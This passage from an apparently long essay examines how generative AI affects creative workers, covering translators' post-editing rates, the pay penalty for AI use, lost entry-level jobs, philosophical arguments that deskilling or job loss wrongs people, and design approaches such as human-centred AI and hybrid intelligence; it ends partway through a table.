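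The draft may also make it harder for the post-editor to think of something better, much as the designers who saw Midjourney's pictures tended to imitate them. A novelist's odd, heavy sentence may be best translated as an equally odd one in English. But if the machine has produced a smooth version with no errors, the post-editor has to reject a sentence that nobody would complain about in order to write that.

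### Paid by the word

In Belgium, agencies paid freelancers an average of about €0.10 a word for translation in 2024 and about 40% less for post-editing (Girletti and Lefer, 2025, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*). Translators can still earn as much per hour from post-editing if it is fast enough. If a translator takes five hours to translate 2,000 words, she earns €200, or €40 an hour. Post-editing the same text at €0.06 a word earns her €120, so she has to finish in three hours to make €40 an hour. If the draft is poor and takes her four hours, she makes €30 an hour.

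Translators paid by the word earn nothing extra for the time a bad draft takes to fix, which may be why most of the Belgian freelancers wanted hourly pay for post-editing. Agencies mostly imposed word rates anyway. Only 21% of the freelancers were satisfied with what they earned from agencies for post-editing, the lowest figure in the survey. Checking a human translator's work paid even less, at about €0.03 a word, so clients paid less for correction than for translation even when no machine was involved.

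Some rates have fallen further since. One translator told Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) that an agency had halved its post-editing rates and asked for another cut a year later.

Many translators dislike post-editing itself as well as the pay. In a 2022 French survey, 57% refused it because they found it uninteresting or badly paid, according to *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026). In a British survey of 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, post-editing made up 23.5% of the average translator's work in 2024, and those who did more of it thought their pay less fair. Post-editing may not have caused their dissatisfaction, since translators who are short of other work may accept more of it. Post-editors with unclear rates and little say in how projects ran also reported lower wellbeing and were more likely to consider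 leaving, according to the institute's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026).

### Translators' jobs, earnings and skills

Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Most respondents said their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many had lost work. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% were considering it and 18% were undecided. These 197 are a small share of the association's roughly 2,750 members, and worried translators may have been more likely to reply. Those considering leaving may also still stay. In the British survey, 66% intended to stay for at least five years.

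Canada's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, has announced it will lay off a quarter of its staff by 2030. Bowker and Rodrigues don't say how much of this is due to AI. There is some evidence of losses elsewhere too. In the Society of Authors' 2024 survey, 36% of translators said they had lost work to AI. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 30% fall in freelance translators' earnings, which could come from lower rates, fewer jobs or both.

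These losses seem to be uneven. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market in which cheaper work is under threat but premium clients still need very good translators. It also mentions anecdotal reports of people leaving the industry and claims of a talent shortage in subtitling, where poor conditions are common. If these accounts are right, employers can run short of skilled people in a field where AI has pushed down pay.

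None of these surveys tested translators' skills, so there is much better evidence that post-editing has changed their jobs and pay than that it has weakened those skills.

### Rajpal's argument

Rajpal believes that other freelancers will follow the translators, and that correction work is a trap. His argument has four steps:

1. Clients use AI to produce routine work that they used to commission.
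2. They hire freelancers to repair the results, for less than they paid for original work.
3. The freelancers practise their craft less, and their skill declines.
4. Better models take over the repairs too, leaving the freelancers without their old craft or any new expertise worth selling.

The first step has good support. Adverts for writing, coding and image work on a large freelance platform fell after the tools came out, and freelancers told Rajpal that clients now generate routine work themselves. The evidence for the second step is solid in translation, but for other creative work Rajpal relies mainly on his interviews, which he has not yet published. He also cites research on programmers, whose work is shifting towards reviewing AI's code, and on security flaws in that code. This research shows that the code needs repair, but not that clients pay less for repairing it.

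The third step is mostly inference. A copywriter who spends her day removing a machine's clichés does have less time to write, and people who stop practising often get worse, but nobody has measured a decline in these freelancers. Rajpal also calls repair low-skill work when he explains why freelancers lose their craft, yet he says that fixing fluent but inaccurate text can be harder than translating from scratch. If repair is that demanding, the people who do it are practising some skill. The argument would be stronger if Rajpal said that repair exercises the ability to find mistakes while the ability to compose weakens, and that clients pay for both as though they took little skill.

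The fourth step is a prediction, though translators' corrections could help bring it about. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that each correction pairs a machine's error with a person's solution, which makes excellent training data. When a translator changes "fire" to "light", the correction may help a later model get the word right, and the translator usually isn't paid extra for it.

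So far, however, post-editing has grown as machine translation has improved, because hardly anyone wanted to correct the terrible early drafts. Demand for correction could still fall once drafts rarely contain mistakes, so Rajpal's prediction may yet come true. AI agents can already carry out a whole task, and if they also check their own work reliably, clients will need fewer people to check it. Some clients may still want a person to take responsibility because, as one of Chechelnitsky's translators said of AI mistakes, "you can't hold it accountable". That may preserve jobs in law and medicine, but a publisher is less likely to pay someone to take responsibility for a detail such as the colour of a lighthouse.

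### Lower pay for using AI

Clients may also pay less simply because AI was involved. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid workers less when those workers had used AI. The gap did not depend on differences in the perceived quality of the work, and it also appeared when participants set real payments for gig workers.

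Participants cut pay partly because they thought the workers had made less effort. They also saw less "agency" in the work, meaning they gave the workers less credit for its main ideas. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Penalization Effect*, found no such penalty when a worker had help from another person. Human help also saves effort, so effort probably isn't the whole explanation.

Workers who kept creative control over the core of a task avoided most of the penalty. An illustrator who draws a cover and asks AI only for criticism should therefore lose little pay, while one who corrects an AI-generated cover should lose a lot. Employment contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the penalty, but freelancers negotiate each job separately and rarely have that protection.

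Rajpal treats correction as the extreme case, because the worker contributes none of the main ideas. This extension is reasonable, but the experiments were about workers who had used AI themselves. A post-editor usually gets the draft from her client, who may feel she does less than a translator or may be grateful to her for fixing it. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

Workers can be just as hard on AI users. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), people who had themselves been judged for relying on AI ranked 20 real workers based on their accuracy and AI use, and they marked down the heavier users. They may have had a reason other than prejudice, because they were paid for predicting how many answers each worker would get right in a second job, and someone who scores 80% with little help may well know more than someone who scores 80% with a lot. That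 reasoning is less convincing as a justification for paying someone less for an equally good finished picture.

### The jobs that taught beginners

Routine work has often served as training. An illustrator's assistant, for example, colours backgrounds for a year and learns why a night scene looks flat by having many of them sent back. D&AD, a British organisation that gives awards for design and advertising, interviewed 197 creative leaders in 30 countries for its *AI & Creativity Report 2026*. It concluded that the industry is cutting the entry-level jobs in which people learned judgement.

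Advertising has some of the better figures on young creative workers. Employees aged 25 and under made up 11.8% of British agency staff in the latest count, down from 17.4% three years earlier, according to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*. In the United States, 20- to 24-year-olds had 6.5% of the jobs in advertising and public relations in 2024, compared with 10.5% in 2019. More than half of agencies have slowed or paused entry-level hiring.

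These are large falls, but only 8% of the British agencies directly blamed AI for cutting staff. That figure could be too low, because agencies might be reluctant to admit that AI has replaced anyone. But agencies have also been merging and reducing costs, and a company that needs to save money for any reason can stop hiring beginners more easily than it can dismiss experienced people. The American figures also start three years before ChatGPT came out. Young people seem to be getting fewer of these jobs, but it is unknown how much of the decline AI caused.

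In a Malaysian study, the economist Calvin Cheng examined exposure to AI more directly, but he looked at job losses rather than hiring. SmarterArticles reports that he found a job-loss rate 78% higher among graduates in highly exposed occupations, with those aged 25 to 34 at greatest risk. Many people in that age group are past their first job, so the study provides little evidence about whether employers still hire beginners.

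In translation, newcomers may have trouble finding anyone to teach them. Trainees used to learn on simple, general texts, which AI increasingly translates. Bowker and Rodrigues asked whether AI had changed translators' willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 in a position to supervise, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing and 7 were more willing. This is a very small group, but the question matters in Quebec because the degrees that lead to certification must include a placement.

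An employer can behave sensibly and still add to the problem. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a professor who wrote in *Science* that he was considering AI instead of a student research assistant, because students take time to become valuable while AI is useful immediately. An agency that trains a designer for three years may also lose her to a competitor. If every agency leaves the training to others, they will all be short of experienced designers later. Creative Boom dates the shortage to 2031, when the juniors whom nobody hired in 2025 would have become senior.

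### More than fixing mistakes

Correction can be skilled and satisfying work. According to Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, post-editing increasingly consists of knowing where AI tends to fail, using tools that estimate a draft's quality, and writing prompts that improve it. Many companies in the industry Slator covers sell such services, but the description fits what people often learn from long experience with a tool. In CIOL's *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026), a marketing translator describes the work as managing risk, since a message can be correct and still offend the people it is meant to attract. Translators need to know the culture as well as the language to spot such problems.

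Some workers also use AI to make their own work more interesting. The translators in Chechelnitsky's study rarely let a language model do the translation itself. One found it better than dictionaries for Sanskrit and other old Indian languages, and another asked it for shorter wording when a phrase had to fit on a screen. Both used AI to help with a problem they had already identified, whereas a post-editor starts with a machine translation and has to check it for errors.

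A similar distinction may explain the success of the credit card agents whose AI system made the first call. The best agents became more creative, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), and they still had to think of what to say. If the system had written their sales pitches and left them to correct the mistakes, they might have had much less use for their creativity. Giving routine work to AI can therefore make a job more interesting if part of the job still requires people to come up with ideas.

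### Learning to judge without making

Foley (2026) reports in *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* that D&AD wants companies to redesign entry-level jobs instead of protecting them as they are, and suggests building them around critique and cultural awareness. This would work only if beginners can learn good judgement without first making a lot of things themselves.

Correcting a draft requires noticing that something is wrong, identifying the fault, and fixing it. A critic needs only the first of these abilities, so people can judge work they couldn't have made, as film critics who have never directed do. Someone who has never drawn may notice that a cover illustration of a lighthouse looks wrong without seeing that the shadows fall towards the lamp. Even if she sees the fault, she can't repaint the shadows.

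Experienced translators tend to think judgement comes from practice. One of Chechelnitsky's participants said students choose the first meaning in a dictionary even when it is wrong for the period or the type of text. Another would not recommend AI to a beginner, because "you have to know what you are doing". But these translators all learned by translating, so they can't compare it with another way of learning. The students might have chosen better after reading more old books, without translating any.

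Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment gives some support to the translators, since the people with AI fell furthest behind at finding faults. But the two participants who took the assistant's code and questioned it did best of all. Two people are too few to show that this works, but their results are a reason to doubt that everyone has to start by making everything themselves.

Making something forces a person to choose. A translator who has tried four versions of a sentence knows why she rejected three, while someone correcting a machine draft may see only that draft. Training in critique could supply the alternatives. For example, a senior translator might give a beginner five versions to rank and then explain where she disagrees with the ranking. Juniors already learned partly by making corrections, as Media Marketing's *D&AD warns that the creative industry is accelerating its work*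 (2026) notes, but they also learned by producing first drafts.

An experiment could compare two groups of trainee translators who receive equally good teaching for a year. One group would translate, and the other would judge and correct machine drafts. Both would then look for mistakes in fluent machine translations and translate a page unaided. If the second group found as many mistakes as the first, employers could train competent post-editors without the old routine translation work. If the second group struggled to translate unaided, though, the profession would still have to decide who would learn to translate.

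## Why losing skills or work might be a moral wrong

An illustrator who loses a commission is worse off, but that doesn't mean anyone has wronged her. Philosophers call a setback to someone's interests a harm. A wrong also requires that somebody failed to do what they owed that person. A runner who comes second has lost something she wanted, but she has a complaint only if, for example, the winner took a short cut. Some philosophers think an injustice can occur without a wrongdoer, because the rules of an economy can be unfair even when everybody obeys them.

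Losing skill or work to AI might be a moral wrong as well as a harm. Four arguments for this view are based on human capacities, meaningful work, fairness and independence.

### Creativity and a good life

In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea of deskilling to morality. People become fair or patient through practice, much as they learn an instrument, and Vallor worried that technology would take away their chances to practise. Žnidarič and colleagues list several ways this could happen, including automation and deference to algorithms, but note that the research is still mostly conceptual.

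Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, a paper in the journal AI & Society, develops a broader argument that covers creativity too. Its main steps are:

1. A flourishing life involves developing and using certain core capacities, and creativity is one of them.
2. People develop these capacities by exercising them, over years and among other people.
3. AI removes occasions for exercising them.
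4. People owe one another surroundings in which everyone can develop these capacities.

If all four are true, a society that lets AI remove too many of those occasions wrongs its members.

Ferdman's other core capacities are thinking well, forming relationships and acting morally, and having the will to persevere when something is hard. She values using these capacities as well as the results. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement if someone climbs it, but not if they arrive by helicopter. By the same reasoning, making a beautiful cover adds less to a person's life if they typed a four-word prompt than if they worked out the picture themselves.

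She distinguishes these capacities from particular skills, such as hunting, basket-weaving or coding. Losing a skill may be harmless, because it can free time for learning another, but losing a core capacity is always a cause for worry. Drawing looks like a skill by this standard. An illustrator who gives it up to write songs still uses her creativity, so Ferdman's argument gives her no reason for regret. The argument would apply to her only if she stopped making things, or made them in a way that hardly used her imagination.

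Ferdman attributes the problem to people's surroundings rather than to weak will. Surroundings invite particular activities, such as reading in a library or scrolling on a phone. She calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few invitations to use a capacity and discourages people from looking for more. Only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Carl Mitcham, would keep up their abilities there by willpower. Her main example is an AI assistant that plans its user's life. Someone who relies on it goes from forming plans to following them, even if the plans are good. An illustrator who always starts from a tool's composition could change in a similar way.

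Learning also depends on other people. A good teacher passes on both a technique and the sense that it is worth having, so the loss of creative jobs could leave learners with fewer chances to learn, even if they never use an AI tool. In Social Europe's *AI Is Threatening More Than Just Creative Jobs* (2024), Daniel Mügge of the University of Amsterdam points out that most musicians get by on teaching children the guitar or the clarinet. He argues that if musicians could no longer make a living, these lessons would disappear too. This is a forecast, and some musicians might teach more if they lost commercial work.

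The claim that AI removes occasions for creativity is the easiest of the four to attack, because AI also lets more people create. Rousse and Scapini (2026) write in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that novices can now produce expert-level output. Klenk (2025) says in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that people who lack certain skills can take part in creative work that used to be closed to them. For example, a man whose hands shake too much to hold a pen can compose a picture by describing it, which gives him an occasion for creativity he didn't have before.

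Ferdman could answer that more pictures don't necessarily mean more creativity. She defines creativity as combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, without relying merely on luck or a mechanical procedure. A user who types "lighthouse, dusk" and keeps the prettiest result has mostly been lucky. But the man with the shaking hands may spend an hour on a lighthouse built from piano keys, rejecting version after version, and it would be hard to deny that he is being creative. AI therefore adds some occasions for creativity and removes others. Nobody has counted them, and the creativity experiments found little lasting decline, so this step of the argument is still unproved.

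Even if the occasions do become rarer, adults may choose what to practise. A woman who would rather play football than draw doesn't owe anyone an explanation, and many liberals think governments should not favour one view of the good life over another. Ferdman's point about surroundings is a good reply to part of this objection. People learn to value a capacity by developing it, so a child who has only ever generated pictures can't easily judge whether drawing is worth the trouble. The reply doesn't work for a 40-year-old illustrator who knows what drawing is like and has had enough of it.

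Ferdman describes a duty to provide surroundings that encourage people to use their capacities, not a duty to make that illustrator continue. This is a reason to keep art classes going, but hardly a reason to ban generators. She also accepts that some automation, such as the washing machine, simply removes drudgery. She is concerned about the cumulative effect of machines taking over writing, planning, navigation, entertainment and much else at once. That concern barely applies to someone who lets AI colour her pictures but still writes, cooks and argues with her friends.

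### Losing the best parts of a job

The Philosophers' Magazine describes work as a primary way in which people develop their abilities, so losing creative work can also mean losing practice. But a job can matter to someone who has plenty of practice elsewhere. An argument from meaningful work can be put like this:

1. Meaningful work is a major good in many people's lives, and they can't easily replace it.
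2. Much of the meaning of creative work comes from having ideas and deciding how to carry them out.
3. Employers and clients are giving those parts of the work to AI.
4. It is wrong to take such a good from people without a strong reason or without giving them a say.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether workers care about the tasks AI can do. They had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks from the O*NET database. At least three of the workers knew each task well. The workers answered 33 questions, such as whether a task needed new ideas, made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. To cover more jobs, the researchers then prompted GPT-4o to answer as a worker would, and collected ratings for 10,131 tasks.

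Ranjit and colleagues used an index based on AI patents to identify tasks that AI could probably perform or greatly speed up. They compared ratings of 3,179 of these exposed tasks with ratings of 2,349 less exposed tasks and found differences on seven of the 33 questions. Less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection, while exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. The arts were among the fields where exposed tasks scored highest for these three qualities. One such task is working out a basic layout, which art directors do.

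This goes against the common expectation that AI will take the drudgery and leave people the interesting work. But when the researchers repeated the comparison using only the human ratings, the difference in creativity was the only one of the seven results that did not hold up. The evidence that exposed tasks are more creative therefore depends on GPT-4o's estimates of what workers would say. The results for happiness and freedom are firmer because the workers' own ratings also show them.

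The differences may also be small. Ranjit and colleagues reported any larger than 0.1 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on average. Workers' ratings differed from one another's by about 1.0 points. Averaging over thousands of tasks cancels out random errors, but it wouldn't correct a consistent bias, such as rating any task with "design" in its description as fun.

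Exposure also doesn't mean AI has taken over a task. An art director could use a generator for layouts and enjoy the work as much as before, or more. Ranjit and colleagues fear mass unemployment less than "mass demoralization," in which people keep their jobs but the work no longer feels like theirs. The Malaysian illustrator Ain Moses, whose job turned into typing prompts and tidying up the results, seems to have experienced something like this. The researchers add that managers, software sellers and technical teams usually decide which tasks to give to AI before workers have a chance to consent.

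The premise most open to challenge is that people can't easily replace meaningful work. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) discusses two philosophers and an economist who think they can. Mark Coeckelbergh points out that many meaningful activities aren't work. John Danaher argues that people find excellence, community and status in hobbies and volunteering, and would find more if jobs didn't take up their time. He considers paid work bad on the whole, partly because of its hierarchies and lack of freedom. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks work matters so much to people mainly because they spend so much of their lives doing it.

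Scripter agrees with Susskind that people in a different society might not need work, but thinks this is little comfort to those who lose it in ours. Paid work still brings respect, a daily routine and a way to contribute, and people without it may come to see themselves as freeloaders. Meaning also builds up over a lifetime. An illustrator who has drawn for thirty years could take up the cello and love it, but it wouldn't continue those thirty years of work.

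This is a good reply for people in mid-career, but it is much weaker for a child who has yet to choose an occupation. Scripter also limits it to the transition to a society in which few people work. He sets aside questions of justice, so he shows that the loss is real but not that it wrongs anyone.

*Labor automation for fair cooperation* could fill this gap with the principle that everyone should benefit from automation in their work, not only in their income. By that standard, a publisher that has a tool do the sketching and an illustrator do the tidying should reverse the roles. It is unclear how far employers must go to meet this standard. A publisher close to bankruptcy may have a strong reason for giving the tool the sketching, and some illustrators might even prefer tidying. A duty to consult workers is easier to defend than a duty to keep their work enjoyable, since the employer doesn't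 have to guess what each of them finds meaningful.

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a publisher cancels an illustrator's £1,000 cover and instead uses an old photograph, a picture from a generator whose maker paid for every image it trained on, or a picture from a generator trained on her work without her permission. She loses £1,000 in each case. If only the last is unjust, the injustice must have to do with how the replacement came about rather than with the loss of the money.

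Ghosh and Fossas (2022), in *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, describe two ways in which AI can exploit artists: companies train models on their work without permission, and profits move from the artists to the models' owners. Together these give an argument from fairness:

1. AI companies have trained their systems on many people's creative work without permission or payment.
2. Clients and AI companies gain from the systems, while some of those people lose income to them.
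3. It is unfair to profit from people's work in a way that leaves them worse off, without their consent and without giving them a share.

So the people who lose income in this way suffer an injustice as well as a harm.

Artists often put the complaint more strongly. Queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) called training AI on their work "theft" and "stealing". One compared it with tracing another fan artist's drawing, which their community condemns. The same community accepts building on a "base", a drawing released for others to use. This artist thought an AI trained on a "consensual dataset" would be more ethical, so the objection was to the lack of consent.

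Critics can reply that nobody has a right to other people's business. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery has no claim against it. The philosopher Tom Parr uses the term "competition harm" for losses that are permissible because there is good reason to preserve the competition that causes them. Human artists also study one another's pictures without paying, and then compete for the same commissions. Critics may ask why learning this way is unfair for a machine if it is fair for a human.

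The best answer is that artists are objecting to the use of their work to make something that competes with them, not to the loss of customers. A baker has no grounds to object to a rival across the street unless the rival is using flour from her storeroom. The comparison isn't exact, since training on a picture doesn't take it away from the artist. But an artist who posts a drawing may expect other people to learn from it, each of whom will need years of practice and can accept only so many commissions. She would hardly have expected a company to use it in a system that makes pictures for millions of people. If what people may do with a work depends partly on what its maker could reasonably expect, this difference in scale matters morally.

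This answer covers fewer people than it first seems to. An illustrator who has never published anything can lose every commission to AI and have no complaint about training, because her work wasn't used. Even if every AI company paid for licences, illustrators could lose just as much work. A fair fee for one artist's pictures among millions might also be very small, however many commissions she lost.

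Another argument doesn't depend on how companies trained their systems. *Structural unemployment and structural injustice* (Wong, 2025) argues that the overall result of automation can be unjust even though firms have no general duty to keep their workers and may do nothing blameworthy by automating. Wong draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom a structural injustice has three features: large groups face domination or lose the means to develop their abilities, the same processes give other people more power or opportunity, and all this happens mostly because people pursue their own aims within accepted rules. On this view, those who take part share a responsibility to improve matters, even though none of them is to blame.

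Wong uses a study of American trade with China to illustrate that an overall gain does not guarantee a fair outcome. The study estimated that cheaper goods raised consumers' purchasing power by $411,464 for every job lost, when such jobs paid about $40,000 a year. The winners could have compensated the losers many times over, but the people who lost their jobs were unlikely to be those who gained most. Similarly, if AI made pictures much cheaper, thousands of small businesses might each save a few hundred pounds, while the illustrators they no longer hired would receive none of the savings.

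Wong's account covers large-scale, involuntary unemployment caused by lasting changes in an economy. Creative workers have lost commissions, but it isn't established that AI has caused large-scale unemployment among them. A freelancer who loses a fifth of her income and finds other work is probably not covered by Wong's account. If the losses grow, his argument will become more relevant, even if nobody behaves worse than before.

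Parr also thinks that society owes something to people who lose their jobs to permissible competition. In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022), he starts from people's own attitudes to the risk of unemployment, so that governments don't have to take a view on the value of work. He concludes that governments should offer retraining as well as benefits. Howard Nye argues that counteracting the effects of technological displacement is required by two opposing political theories, that of John Rawls, who wanted inequalities to benefit the worst off, and that of Robert Nozick, who defended strong property rights. If Nye is right, an illustrator may be entitled to public help even if she has no complaint against the publisher who dropped her.

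Some employers and software companies may also wrong workers by misleading them. The philosopher Tom Sorell raises this complaint about deceptive promises of assistance.

### Skills that independence rests on

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that some skills are fundamental because people's autonomy, their ability to govern their own lives, depends on them. The paper uses this idea to explain why it seems harmless to let a robot clean the floor or a calculator do the sums, but wrong to let a language model decide whom to date. It names three kinds of fundamental skills: the ability to make informed decisions throughout one's life, the skills that democratic decisions require, and abilities that AI can't simulate, such as moral thinking.

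Applied to creative work, the argument is:

1. People need certain skills to run their own lives and to take part in collective decisions.
2. Those who hand these skills over to AI become dependent on it.
3. People have strong reason to avoid such dependence, and to avoid pushing others into it.
4. Some creative skills are among the skills in question.

The conference paper supports its view by arguing that such dependence is unhealthy and by appealing to the value of human autonomy. It also considers an electromagnetic pulse, which could disable electronics over a wide area and leave people with only their own skills. Finally, it appeals to the right to an open future, the idea that adults shouldn't close off choices a child may later want to make. For example, children whose school never taught them to write without AI would find it harder to become novelists if they later wanted to.

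The claim that creative skills belong on the list is the most doubtful. Skills have always become obsolete, and people have often worried too much about it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories. He may have been right, but few people would give up writing to get their memories back. Communications of the ACM lists more recent cases of workers displaced by technology, including archers by gunpowder, scribes by printing, and secretaries by personal computers. In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the blogger carlolc argues that losing long division to the calculator was no real loss because people no longer needed it. The same could become true of drawing a lighthouse by hand.

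One reply is that the past may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor accepts that automation has eventually created new areas of human expertise, but she thinks current technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern because machine expertise is becoming an attractive substitute for human judgement. A scribe who lost his job to the printing press could learn to edit or set type, but an illustrator who moves from drawing to art direction may find that AI can also choose between covers. This prediction could be wrong, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that people need to know how to draw.

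A better reply is that people can lose many skills but would still need some even if AI worked perfectly. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) considers a case in which AI carries out every task without error once someone has specified the goals. People would still have to decide what they wanted, ask for reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or change harmful arrangements, and take part in shared life. Calculators never threatened these abilities, because their users still decided what to calculate. For a student who hands in a fluent essay, being unable to explain its main claim is a more serious loss than missing practice at typing.

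Writing probably belongs on the list, because people often find out what they think by trying to put it into words. Mügge gives the example of a diary, which can bring out frustrations and longings that the writer would otherwise never have expressed. Someone who asked a model to write her diary might not notice that she wanted to leave her job. The same case is harder to make for drawing. Some people do think by drawing, and a designer may understand a building only after sketching it, but most people manage well without it.

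Professional dependence is also different from losing one's autonomy. Klenk mentions people who were distressed when an update changed the chatbot they had grown attached to. An illustrator who relies on one company's model is similarly vulnerable because an update could change the look of her work overnight. But photographers depended on film manufacturers, and hardly anyone thought they had given up control of their lives. The illustrator's dependence is a business risk that an adult may reasonably decide to take.

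### An artist who stops drawing and an artist who loses every client

Suppose Ines, an illustrator, has a guaranteed income for life. At forty she stops drawing, because an image generator makes pictures she likes well enough. Ten years later she can no longer draw a convincing hand. Paul, another illustrator, practises every day and draws as well as ever, but his clients have all switched to generators and he earns nothing.

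Ines has lost a skill without losing any income, and it is hard to say who has wronged her. If she now spends her days writing plays, she is still being creative, so Ferdman wouldn't count her as worse off. If she does nothing more creative than press a button, Ferdman would say that her life is poorer, but she still made the choice knowing what drawing was like. Ferdman would instead blame her surroundings if she stopped because the local studio closed, her friends gave up and every program she opened offered her a finished picture. Even then, it might be impossible to find anyone who had treated her badly.

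Whatever her income, she can also object if a company profited from training AI on her old drawings without her consent. Her complaint is weaker than Paul's because the company hasn't cost her any money. But a person can be wronged without becoming poorer, as when a neighbour borrows her car without asking and returns it with a full tank.

Paul still has his skills, so the arguments from human capacities and independence give him little basis for complaint. His claim rests on meaningful work and fairness. If companies trained the generators on his pictures without permission, he can argue that they used his work to replace him. If they used only licensed pictures by other people, he can't make that argument, even though his loss is the same. He may still have a claim to retraining or other public support, particularly if thousands of illustrators are in the same position.

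A guaranteed income would solve only part of Paul's problem. Wong describes three kinds of deprivation that can follow unemployment: material hardship, psychological strain, and a loss of standing among other people. The income would address the first. If Scripter is right, Paul may still feel that he has no place in a society that judges people by their jobs, and that his thirty years of work have come to nothing.

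That feeling would be hard to turn into a claim against his old clients. They never promised to hire him forever, and a right to their business would force them to buy pictures they didn't want. He could give his drawings away instead, and people might love them. If nobody wanted them even then, he would be unlucky, but nobody would have wronged him by looking at something else.

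## Designing tools that keep or build skill

Ferdman thinks people may stop using their abilities because of what their surroundings encourage them to do. For example, an illustrator has little reason to draw a picture if a program gives her a finished one. But designers choose what a program offers, and some researchers argue that designers could build AI tools that preserve or even improve people's skills. These proposals come mainly from the fields of human-centred AI and hybrid intelligence. Experiments have tested parts of the idea, mostly in mathematics and essay writing.

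### Automation without loss of control

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a tool can be high on both. Engineers have often assumed instead that the more a machine does, the less its user controls. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, for example, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. One of Shneiderman's examples of a tool that is high on both is the phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it.

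Designers of human-centred AI usually aim for this combination, especially in complex tasks that involve creative decisions. Shneiderman accepts that other combinations are sometimes better. An airbag has to inflate without the driver's input, and a piano needs no automation because people play it for the satisfaction of mastering it. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its designers trusted an automatic system so completely that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates his framework, adds that designers should consider where human learning matters most.

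The three ways of making the lighthouse cover fall in different parts of Shneiderman's grid. When the publisher's employee generates the cover, automation is high. Her control is low if she takes the first result, and higher if she pins comments to the picture until the keeper looks right. When the illustrator sketches and a tool finishes the picture, automation is high, and her control can be high too if she can change any part of the result. When the illustrator draws everything and asks the tool only for criticism, her control is high and automation is low, as with the piano.

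The arrangement closest to the human-centred ideal therefore has a tool do the illustrator's final drawing and colouring. She may control every shadow in the picture without practising how to paint one, just as someone who takes excellent photographs with a phone may not know how to set an aperture. Shneiderman groups building competence with playing the piano, where human control is high and automation is low. He doesn't claim that control preserves skill, and he lists deskilling among the difficult questions that remain. He gives good reasons for letting illustrators adjust and undo what a tool does, but he doesn't explain how they would keep the skills the tool replaces.

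### Learning as part of the design

In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) define the term as combining human and artificial intelligence to achieve complex goals, with better results than either could reach alone and with each continuously learning from the other. They add that assessing such a system requires measuring how much the people in it have learned as well as how good the joint result is.

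Their example, like Haase and Pokutta's, is AlphaGo, which learned from expert players' moves and then surprised professionals with moves of its own. Although DeepMind had built it to win rather than to teach, the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that players now felt freer and were trying new styles.

*Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that the learning condition excludes most systems that use both human and machine intelligence. With Teachable Machine, for instance, a user trains a program to classify things but learns nothing new. The objection is fair if the aim is to name all such systems, but the strict definition is more useful for protecting skills, because a company can't meet it merely by having a person approve the machine's output.

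A harder problem is that the definition's two goals, getting the best result now and helping people learn, can conflict. To get the best cover today, a publisher should give each task to the person or tool that does it better. A first-year assistant colours worse than the tool, so the tool should do the colouring. But she will learn to colour only if she does some of it, including some she does badly. Dellermann and colleagues expected people to contribute flexibility, creativity and empathy while machines handled repetitive tasks and large amounts of data, but image generators now propose compositions as well. If publishers always give tasks to whichever does them better, people will have fewer tasks to learn from each time the tools improve.

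### People in, on and out of the loop

In *Deskilling, Upskilling, and Reskilling*, Rafner, Dellermann and colleagues (2022) apply hybrid intelligence to deskilling, which they discuss at the level of individuals, organisations and society. Workers can lose skills that their daily work would otherwise have maintained, and managers can unintentionally cause this across a whole organisation. In publishing, for example, an illustrator's shading might get worse, or an art department might have nobody who can repair a bad generated cover. A whole country might have too few people who can teach drawing. A loss at one level doesn't always reach the next, since a department with ten illustrators can cope if one of them loses some skill.

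Rafner and colleagues compare four arrangements of people and AI and argue that hybrid intelligence is particularly suited to managing the risk. *A Multi-Dimensional Development and Deployment Framework for Hybrid Intelligence* (Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues, 2023) describes four such arrangements, illustrated here with book covers.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
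| Human out of the loop | Nothing while the system runs | A self-publishing site generates a cover for every new book |
| Human on the loop | Oversees a largely automatic process and judges its output | An editor looks through the generated covers and rejects the bad ones |
| Human in the loop | Exercises judgement throughout the task | An illustrator sketches and corrects while a tool does the finishing |
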